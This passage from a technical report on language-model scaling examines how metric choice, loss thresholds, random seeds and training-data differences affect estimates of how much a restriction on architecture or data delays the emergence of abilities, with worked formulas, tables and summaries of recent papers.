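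For the third test, they tried to create sudden abilities in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

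The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their own claim covers only some of the reported cases.

### What the choice of metric does to a cost estimate

Suppose a restriction lowers per-token accuracy by one percentage point and answers are 20 tokens long. The table shows the effect at three levels of ability. The last two columns give the number of test questions each model would have to answer for the difference to reach two standard errors, again assuming independent errors.

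| Per-token accuracy, without and with the restriction | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match | Questions needed with exact match | Questions needed with per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.69 | 6.0, 6.2 | 0.08%, 0.06% | 140,000 | 850 |
| 0.85, 0.84 | 3.0, 3.2 | 3.9%, 3.1% | 4,000 | 520 |
| 0.95, 0.94 | 1.0, 1.2 | 36%, 29% | 370 | 210 |

If the first row describes the comparison between small models, a developer who uses exact match will almost certainly record no drop in the score. GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions, and each small model would get about one answer right on a test of that size. If the last row describes the target scale, the same one-point drop in token accuracy lowers exact match by 7 points. The developer could have detected the one-point drop in the small models by counting correct tokens on fewer than 1,000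 questions.

The drop in per-token accuracy may not stay at one percentage point as models grow, and it is often more natural to work with the loss. Since p = e^(−loss), exact match on an n-token answer is about e^(−n · loss). A restriction that adds δ to the per-token loss on the answer therefore multiplies exact match by e^(−nδ), whatever the starting level. A drop in per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.69 raises the loss by about 0.0144, which multiplies exact match on a 20-token answer by 0.75. If the restriction still added 0.0144 at the target scale, exact match would fall from 36% to 27%. δ is measured on the tokens of correct answers, and it can be much larger or smaller than the gap in pretraining loss.

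The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that token errors are independent. If they aren't, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 could have an exact match rate anywhere from zero to 70% on 20-token answers. It would be 70% if the model got 70% of the answers completely right and every token of the others wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, although it described GPT-3's arithmetic fairly well. It is likely to be less accurate for problems that a model either has the method to solve or doesn't. A developer can test the assumption by scoring answers of several lengths and checking whether exact match falls geometrically with length.

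### A threshold that remains under smooth metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities seem to be missing from weaker models even when measured with smooth metrics. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested copies saved roughly every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

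"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. On every test, models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve. On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, performance improved steadily as loss fell, starting from the highest losses. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these four.

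The question format doesn't seem to explain the difference. RACE, one of the eight tests with steady improvement, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt. But its questions are about a passage the model is given, and Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because the model has to supply the knowledge itself.

To answer the argument about metrics, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Like accuracy, the probability was flat at losses above about 2.2 and rose at lower losses. The Brier score was already improving above 2.2, which seems at first to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

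But a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. MMLU has four options per question, and each position is correct equally often. A model that knows nothing and always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A second model that also knows nothing, but gives every option a probability of 0.25, scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Its Brier score is much better, though it has no more ability than the first. The best possible score without looking at the question is 0.75, so that is the chance level. Du and colleagues' models beat it only once their loss had fallen to about 2.2.

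The same reasoning weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues suspect that the Brier scores in that experiment were divided by the number of options, because some would be implausibly low otherwise. If so, the chance levels for the four tasks were 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. The smooth curve would then mostly show smaller models getting closer to assigning equal probability to each option.

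A developer comparing a restricted and an unrestricted model can make the same mistake. If their Brier scores on a four-option test are 0.90 and 0.80, the models differ clearly on a smooth metric, but the restricted model may not have lost any ability that anyone wants, because neither model can answer the questions yet.

What Du and colleagues found is less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests. Below the threshold, performance climbed gradually, so the curve has a bend in it and not a cliff. They applied continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams, which leaves the p^n argument about long answers largely untouched: GSM8K gives no partial credit, and a smoother score might well have shown earlier progress there. The value of 2.2 also belongs to their text and their tokens. They warn that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable, which matters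 for data filters. (With a scaling law for the same recipe, a loss threshold can be converted into an amount of compute.)

### Whether the jumps "evaporate"

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes or the test set grows. Berti and colleagues dispute this, and some of their objections are stronger than others.

Their best objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues used a logarithmic axis to show that accuracy on the larger test sets improved smoothly. On that axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as one from 10% to 100%. On longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest. The extra data showed that small models have a little of the ability, but the large model is still far more useful to someone who needs correct sums.

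Berti and colleagues also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to using edit distance to measure how useful a model is, but it matters less for detecting early progress, because getting more digits right is still a sign that the model is learning to add.

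They also object to the BIG-Bench analysis's criterion for emergence. The score it used divides the range of results across model sizes by the typical step from one size to the next, and they report that the analysis required a value above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. A lower cutoff would probably have added metrics to the list, but it would not affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-annotated list.

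Performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, jumped even when the metric gave partial credit. The translation result is weak evidence that the metric didn't produce the jump, because translation was scored with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared by the output and a reference translation. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, small changes in the error rate per token produced sharp changes in BLEU, so partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth metric.

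Later studies that Berti and colleagues summarize disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly. One trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how much the models learned from the biographies, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous metric. Another study examined two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But a leaderboard combines models trained with many different recipes. If each recipe produced a sudden jump at a different model size, the pooled curve would still rise gradually.

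On the evidence so far, much of the suddenness comes from the metric when long answers are scored by exact match, and a developer can detect progress earlier by giving partial credit. On hard multiple-choice exams, though, there seems to be a range of losses at which models really have no ability to measure.

### Probability on the wrong options

Even above the threshold, multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from small models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines which step in the scoring makes them hard to forecast, using five families of openly available models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

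To score a question, the researchers first computed the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could have written. They divided this by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. They then used the share to compute the Brier score or accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. For each question, they measured how closely the score at each step followed training compute across the models in a family.

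On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the raw probability of the correct option rose reliably with compute, with a rank correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the calculation also included the wrong options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Switching from there to the Brier score changed little, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

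This happens because models also change how much probability they put on wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02, the most likely wrong option 0.01, and the other two almost nothing. A larger model gives the first two 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct answer, but the correct option's share has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the question now counts as wrong. In the models studied, probability on the correct and incorrect options tended to rise together, but for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can change whether a question counts as correct without any opposite shift to cancel it.

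The raw probability of the correct option is the easiest quantity to extrapolate, but Du and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure of a multiple-choice ability. A model can raise the probability of every option at once, for example by learning the style of exam answers, without getting better at picking out the correct one. The correct option's share of the total probability across the options does measure the ability, but it is hard to extrapolate. In a small comparison, it makes sense to record the probabilities of all the options, so that a developer can see whether a restriction made the right answer less likely or a wrong one more likely.

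### Runs that acquire a skill and runs that do not

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that, for some skills, training runs that differ only in the random seed can divide into a group that acquires the skill and a group that doesn't. For those skills, it is wrong to assume, as this section has so far, that a model of a given size has one level of ability.

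Their clearest case is addition with small transformers. They trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (units that each select which earlier tokens to use), some runs suddenly succeeded, though most still failed. The proportion of successful runs then rose gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained one model at each size could get a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. The jump might come at a size well above the smallest one that can learn the task.

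The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The grouping therefore isn't an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

They then looked for the same pattern in larger language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have cost too much, so they took two openly available Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They continued training each model with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one with accuracy near zero and the other at or above the chance level of 25%. The larger model's runs all scored around or above 25%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters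 across runs, but the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak.

A score near zero on a four-option test is far below chance, so the failed runs had not learned to answer in the required format. The experiment therefore mostly tests relearning a format after partial damage and gives only indirect evidence about how knowledge or reasoning develops in ordinary pretraining.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with ordinary pretraining from the Pythia family, which has ten complete runs with different seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in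 training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the runs that learned it, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply, often between one saved copy of the model and the next.

The researchers traced the change to the model's attention. In the checkpoint saved just after the jump, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the place where the sequence had occurred before. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads into the checkpoint saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could apparently already do the rest of the task and lacked only the right attention patterns.

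They saw the same abrupt learning in an artificial task where each output depended on 3 of 16 input bits. Telling the model which bits to attend to made it learn almost at once. The attention-free MLP-Mixer learned the right pattern far more efficiently than a transformer. This is only one artificial task, but it suggests that restricting a model's architecture could change when and how reliably it acquires a skill.

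Suppose that a skill is worth 80 points on a test, that 60% of unrestricted runs acquire it, and that 50% of restricted runs do. The restriction costs 8 points on average. With one seed on each side, the developer never measures anything close to 8:

- Half the time, both models have the skill or both lack it, and the measured cost is zero.
- With a probability of 30%, only the unrestricted model has it, and the measured cost is 80 points.
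- With a probability of 20%, only the restricted model has it, and the restriction appears to add 80 points.

A difference between success rates of 60% and 50% reaches two standard errors only with about 200 seeds on each side. Ordinary variation between seeds is a minor problem by comparison. If a developer can run ten seeds per side, reporting the proportion of successful runs separately from their average score makes the results easier to interpret. A restriction might make models less likely to acquire a skill without weakening it in those that do, and a larger model might then acquire it nearly every time.

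These findings fit less well with those of Du and colleagues, whose models with equal loss performed about equally well. One likely reason is that Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested single prompts, while an exam such as MMLU draws on many small skills. If each skill emerges at a random point, the total score can still rise smoothly. Seeds are therefore likely to matter most on narrow tests, including those written to check one ability that a restriction might damage.

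### Matching the score to the question

The best way to find out whether a restriction has any effect on a small model is to measure the model's loss on correct answers or its per-token accuracy. Both change before exact match does and need far fewer test questions. For multiple-choice tests, the developer also needs to know the chance level of the smooth score being used, since differences between scores that are worse than chance may not reflect any ability.

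A smooth score is a poor guide to how much usefulness a customer would lose from the restriction. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. For such work, exact match at the target scale is much closer to what people pay for. This is less clear for essays or advice, where a slightly worse answer is often still worth having. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind.

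Developers who need the thresholded score can estimate it from the small runs in two ways. They can use a very large test set, which is practical for arithmetic because a computer can generate the questions, but not for exams that experts have to write. Or they can measure the loss gap on correct answers in small models, extrapolate it, and convert it to exact match with the formula above. The second method needs fewer test questions, but its result depends heavily on answer length. A loss gap of 0.0144 removes 25% of correct answers when answers are 20 tokens long and 76% when they are 100 tokens long.

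Developers should choose a metric before looking at the results. BIG-Bench alone offers about 40 metrics for more than 200 tasks, so a developer could probably find one metric on which a restriction appears to cause no loss in performance and another on which it appears to cause a severe one.

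## Turning a loss penalty into a delay before an ability appears

A restriction that adds 0.02 to the pretraining loss might raise the compute an ability requires by a third, quadruple it, or put the ability out of reach, depending on how far the ability's loss threshold lies above the irreducible loss. A developer can calculate the delay from a scaling law, but only by assuming that models with equal loss have equal abilities. This assumption is roughly true when the training text stays the same, but can be badly wrong when it changes.

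### The delay formula

Suppose that an ability appears when the pretraining loss falls below a threshold η, as Du and colleagues found for exam questions at a loss of about 2.2. Suppose also that the unrestricted model's loss falls with training compute C as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, A sets the size of the reducible loss, and α is an exponent on compute, not on the number of parameters.

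The unrestricted model gains the ability once its reducible loss is down to η − L∞. If the restriction adds a constant δ to the loss at every scale, the restricted model has to get its reducible loss down to η − L∞ − δ. Cutting the reducible loss by a factor of f takes f^(1/α) times the compute, so

compute with the restriction ÷ compute without it = ((η − L∞) / (η − L∞ − δ))^(1/α)

With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.02, the results are:

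- If the threshold lies 0.5 above the irreducible loss, the restricted model needs (0.5/0.48)^6.67, or 1.3 times the compute.
- If it lies 0.1 above, the restricted model needs (0.1/0.08)^6.67, or 4.4 times the compute.
- If it lies 0.02 above, the restricted model would need a reducible loss of zero, so it never gains the ability.

The delay grows because each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. With this exponent, a doubling removes about 10% of the remaining reducible loss. When 0.5 is left, a doubling lowers the loss by 0.05, so less than half a doubling makes up for the restriction's penalty of 0.02. When only 0.1 is left, a doubling lowers the loss by 0.01, and making up the same penalty takes more than two doublings.

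If the compute of a developer's largest run quadruples every year, needing 1.3 times the compute delays an ability by a little over two months, and needing 4.4 times delays it by about thirteen months. If the unrestricted model needs 10^25 FLOPs to reach the threshold and the restricted one needs 4.4·10^25, only the unrestricted model has the ability at target scales between those two numbers. The formula also covers gradual improvement if η is the loss at which models reach a chosen score.

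In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model that had an ability at a loss of 1.97 and lacked it at 1.99, the threshold was 1.98 and the irreducible loss 1.82, a distance of 0.16. The corrected Chinchilla constants imply a compute exponent of 0.348 × 0.366 / (0.348 + 0.366), or about 0.18, if the developer splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens. The restricted model would therefore need about 2.1 times as much compute as the unrestricted one to reach the threshold.

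### How uncertain the delay is

For a threshold 0.1 above the irreducible loss, using an exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.15 reduces the delay from 4.4 times the compute to 3.5 times.

An error in the irreducible loss can change the estimated delay much more. Suppose the developer estimates that the threshold is 0.1 above the irreducible loss, but could be off by 0.05 in either direction. The true distance is then between 0.05 and 0.15, and the delay is anywhere from 2.6 to 30 times the compute. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, suspect that such errors are often the cause when their own predictions fail.

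Sometimes a developer can avoid estimating the irreducible loss. A restricted model with a constant penalty δ reaches the threshold loss η at the same compute at which the unrestricted model reaches η − δ. If the developer has already trained unrestricted models with losses above η and below η − δ, they can read the compute for each of these two losses from the curve and divide the compute at η − δ by the compute at η. This works for thresholds that earlier models have already passed. For an ability that no model has yet, the developer has to extrapolate the curve, which requires an estimate of the irreducible loss.

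### Constant offsets and compute multipliers

The formula assumes that the penalty stays at 0.02 however large the models get. A restriction might instead make training less efficient without changing the loss that models eventually approach. In that case the restricted model needs k times the compute to reach any given loss, and its scaling law is

L(C) = L∞ + A · (C/k)^(−α)

A compute-multiplier penalty raises the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, so the gap in loss between the two models shrinks as they grow. If the reducible loss in a small run is 1.00 without the restriction and 1.02 with it, and the scaling exponent is 0.15, then the multiplier is k = 1.02^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.14. The restricted model therefore needs about 14% more compute to match the unrestricted one, at every scale and for every ability.

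The table compares the two readings of the same small gap. The second column gives the compute the unrestricted model needs, as a multiple of the small run's compute.

| Threshold, above the irreducible loss | Compute without the restriction | Increase if the gap stays at 0.02 | Increase if the restriction is a compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.3 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.2 | 46,000 | 2.0 times | 1.14 times |
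| 0.1 | 4.6 million | 4.4 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.05 | 470 million | 30 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.02 | 210 billion | never reached | 1.14 times |

The difference between "very late" and "never" in the bottom row has no practical importance yet. If the small run is a 400-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens, it takes about 2·10^19 FLOPs and has a reducible loss of about 1.0. The unrestricted model would then need about 4·10^30 FLOPs to come within 0.02 of the irreducible loss, and nobody is about to train a model with that much compute. In the row for 0.1, however, the unrestricted model needs only about 9·10^25 FLOPs, and the two readings differ by a factor of almost four.

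Over-training is a well-measured example of a compute multiplier. An over-trained model sees more tokens per parameter than the ratio that gives the lowest loss for its training compute. Developers over-train because smaller models are cheaper to run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained models of 11 to 411 million parameters on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, where about 20 was close to the best ratio. Over-training raised the constant A but left the exponent nearly unchanged. If the exponent is 0.15, their law implies that using 16 times the best ratio raises the reducible loss by about 9%, so reaching the same loss takes 1.75 times the compute at any scale.

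Constant offsets are likely when a restriction removes something that more compute cannot replace. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six collections of text, including general web text and computer code, and extrapolated each model family's loss on the other collections. Even at the extrapolated limit, models trained on one collection often had substantially higher loss on a second collection than models trained on that second collection.

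### Which runs can distinguish them

A comparison at one small model size cannot show whether a penalty is an offset or a multiplier, because both scaling laws fit the two resulting losses exactly. More seeds at that size would measure the gap of 0.02 more precisely but would not show how it changes with scale.

To tell whether the penalty is an offset or a multiplier, the developer needs to repeat the comparison at several model sizes. If it is an offset, the gap stays at 0.020. If it is a multiplier, the gap falls to 0.014 at ten times the compute, 0.010 at a hundred times and 0.007 at a thousand times. Suppose the developer trains four seeds of each recipe at the original size and at a hundred times the compute, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005. The drop of 0.010 expected from a multiplier is then two standard errors. That is a usable minimum, and a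 third size in between would help show whether one odd result is responsible for the outcome. Each recipe needs its own tuning at each size, because a penalty caused by poor tuning also tends to shrink as models grow.

Many restrictions probably combine the two effects. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a relationship that covers both, comparing pairs of models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training text. Written for a restricted and an unrestricted model, it is

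L(restricted) = L∞′ + K · (L(unrestricted) − L∞)^κ

- L∞′ is the restricted recipe's own irreducible loss. A pure offset has L∞′ = L∞ + δ, with K and κ equal to 1.
- K scales the reducible loss. A pure compute multiplier has K = k^α, with the two irreducible losses equal and κ equal to 1.
- κ is the ratio of the two recipes' exponents. If it isn't 1, the compute penalty itself grows or shrinks with scale, and the curves may cross.

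Across the pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so a developer should not simply assume κ = 1. Both extremes come from comparing general web text with code. Each model's loss was measured on its own training text, so these values don't show which dataset makes a better model.

When κ is 1, plotting the restricted model's loss against the unrestricted model's gives a straight line. An offset raises the line without changing its slope, while a multiplier makes it slightly steeper. If half of the original 0.02 gap is an offset and the other half comes from a multiplier, an ability with a threshold 0.1 above the irreducible loss needs 2.2 times the compute, which is between the 1.14 and 4.4 in the table.

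A developer who already has a scaling law for the unrestricted recipe can skip many of the training runs. In one test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took a scaling law fitted to 88 models trained on one dataset and used the relationship above to convert it into a law for a new dataset, using only eight models trained on the new data. The converted law explained about 99% of the variation in loss across all 88 models they had trained on the new dataset for comparison, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted to the eight new models alone explained between 45% and 97%, depending on the dataset.

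This is good evidence that eight restricted models can be enough to describe the restricted curve over the range of sizes already trained. It is weaker evidence that eight can separate an offset from a multiplier, because two laws with different irreducible losses can fit the same small models almost equally well. The researchers checked their predictions only up to 20 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. They also kept the architecture and training method fixed, so applying the relationship to a restriction on architecture means extrapolating to architectures they didn't test.

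### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Every delay in the table depends on the restricted model gaining an ability at the same loss as the unrestricted one. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested when this holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Then they changed one thing about the training and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

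Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokenizer moved it only slightly, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba. Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in an internal state that it updates with each token. Changing the model's size, the context length or the optimizer settings did not move the curve.

The table below shows some of their individual comparisons. All six models have about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, C4 is a broader collection of web text, and The Pile mixes many sources (here without copyrighted material). The third column gives the loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text. The fourth gives the average loss on five text collections, which are the same for every model, and the fifth gives the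 average loss on the correct answers in five tests, including MMLU.

| Architecture | Training text | Loss on own text | Loss on five collections | Loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
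| Mamba | C4 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss on the five text collections, 3.58. On MMLU answers, one has a loss of 2.24 and the other 5.33. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the choice of training text made no difference. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on ordinary text, but much higher losses on the test answers than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

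When trained on the same text, the two architectures are much closer, though not identical. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama's loss on the test answers is 0.16 higher than Mamba's at the same pretraining loss. A slightly smaller Llama model has a pretraining loss 0.08 higher than the first Llama model and a loss on the test answers 0.32 higher. A difference of 0.16 on the answers therefore corresponds to about 0.04 of pretraining loss, twice the penalty of 0.02 in the worked example. The differences between architectures are much smaller on The Pile and C4, and the table compares single models, so part of the FineWeb-Edu difference may be due to chance. Even so, the link between loss and ability is too imprecise for calculating a delay from a penalty of a few hundredths, unless the developer checks the link on the architectures in question.

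"Ability" in this work means the loss on the correct answer, not the test score. Mamba, for example, never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the curve. The result therefore does not show that models with equal loss get equal scores. Du and colleagues did find equal scores at equal loss, but they held the architecture, tokenizer and training text fixed.

The dependence on training text arises because pretraining loss is an average over all the held-out text, while an ability depends on the loss on a particular kind of text. Suppose a subject makes up 1% of the tokens and a filter removes it from training. If the filtered model's loss on that subject is 1.0 higher, its average loss rises by only 0.01. For a general ability with a threshold 0.5 above the irreducible loss, the formula would convert this increase into 14% more compute. But on the removed subject,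 the probability of a typical correct token has fallen by nearly two-thirds, and more compute spent on the same filtered text may never restore it.

### How well loss predicts scores on tests

Evidence on test scores is mixed even when the training text stays the same. Gadre and colleagues reported an early success. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted the law

average error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

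where L is the loss on held-out text and ε, k and γ come from the fit. They averaged the error rate over 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 percentage points or more above chance. Using models that took a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value for one training dataset, 0.14% for another and 2.94% for a third.

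The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the prediction error to over 10%. Predictions for individual tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, the predicted error rate was off by 26% for one dataset and by about 80% for the other two.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the full set of 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had collected. Performance closely followed a linear trend, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend at all, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

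Only some of these failures count against the delay formula. When performance stays flat and then rises sharply, it doesn't follow a linear trend, but a loss threshold makes sense for that kind of task. Noisy and trendless tasks are a bigger problem, because two models with equal loss may get quite different scores, or the scores may be poor measures of either model's ability. When performance rises and then falls, the formula could give the compute at which the restricted model gains the ability but not show that larger models lose it again.

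Small details of a test can also change the pattern. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks found in both this collection and the newer DataDecide experiments by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in the older experiments but followed a clean trend in the newer ones. The older version had fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the newer results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, so they aren't evidence that loss doesn't matter. Both sets of experiments may share biases that the comparison can't reveal, and the paper acknowledges that better measurement could make more tasks predictable.

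A forecast of the average may be enough for a developer choosing between two general-purpose architectures. But a restriction that cuts accuracy on one of 17 tasks from 60% to 30% lowers the average by less than 2 points, so a developer who wants to know whether a restriction will stop a model from writing correct code needs a forecast for that ability. The developer should first check that scores on it follow the loss in the models already trained.

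### Where the conversion is defensible

The conversion is best supported for restrictions on architecture, because the developer can hold the training text fixed. Lourie and colleagues also point out that if one model reaches every loss with less compute than another, and equal loss means equal ability, then the first model gains every ability with less compute, including abilities that nobody can predict. A developer who has shown that an architectural restriction acts as a 14% compute multiplier therefore doesn't need to know any loss thresholds, unless part of the penalty is an offset.

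The exceptions may include the architectures that safety researchers care about most. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares the usual pre-norm transformer with a design called Keel in very deep networks. At one learning rate, pre-norm had a slightly lower training loss but Keel did better on the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work in which models that grew deeper during training had an unusual relationship between loss and accuracy. They also suspect that sharing parameters between a model's input and output layers may shift this relationship.

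A rule that keeps a model's reasoning in readable text might forbid architectures that run the same layers many times before producing a word. If the extra passes help with reasoning more than with predicting ordinary text, comparing pretraining losses would understate how much capability is lost by following the rule. No experiment described here tests this directly. A developer considering such a rule should compare the forbidden and permitted architectures on reasoning tasks at equal loss before converting the loss penalty into a delay.

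The choice of optimizer matters because a new architecture often needs new optimizer settings. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two optimizers on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The losses differed by 0.017, but average accuracy on seven tasks was 41.7% and 42.0%, and neither optimizer was consistently better. The similar accuracies don't show that the loss gap was meaningless, because with a reducible loss near 1.0, a gap of 0.017 is equivalent to about 12% more compute, which would hardly change the accuracy of such a small model. Models of this size are also near chance on several of the tasks.

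A delay calculated from pretraining loss may not carry over to the finished product, because almost every model that people use has had further training of some kind. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studied models of up to 4 billion parameters, pretrained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The models were then trained further on specific tasks. For a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average results after further training on reasoning tasks. If a restriction comes with different optimizer settings, the developer should give both small models the same further training and compare them again.

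Converting a loss penalty into a delay is not defensible for restrictions on data, because models trained on different data can have equal loss but unequal ability, and which model has the lower loss can depend on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, on questions about conversations. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code. A filter that removes a subject raises the same problem, so results from filtering experiments are a better guide than any formula based on average loss.

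A developer can still forecast the effect of a data restriction on one ability at a time, by measuring both models' losses on correct answers to the same questions and fitting a separate curve for each. Brandfonbrener and colleagues made forecasts of this type by training eight small models on a new dataset, then using them and a large model already trained on other text to predict the answer losses of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new dataset. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.6% on HellaSwag, 2.8% on the humanities questions in MMLU and 10.2% on ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions. On an answer loss of 2.5, an error of 1.6% is 0.04. A developer could use forecasts like these to see that a filter will badly damage an ability, but they are too coarse for detecting a penalty of 0.02 or converting it into a delay.

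## Detecting an ability before small models show it

Two small models can both score at chance on a test while one of them is much closer to having the ability being tested. A developer can detect the difference by finetuning both models on the task, by letting them attempt each question thousands of times, or by measuring how much probability they give to correct answers. These methods predict fairly well which of two training recipes will produce an ability first, but they predict less reliably how far behind the other will be. Finetuning can also hide a loss of ability caused by a data filter, because it can teach the model what the filter removed.

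### Finetuning on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning on a task moves the task's loss threshold towards weaker models, and that more finetuning data moves it further. They used the openly available OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, both before and after finetuning.

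They describe accuracy as flat down to the threshold and rising in a straight line after that:

accuracy = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

- L is the model's pretraining loss before finetuning.
- D is the number of finetuning examples, and E(D) is the loss threshold after finetuning on that many.
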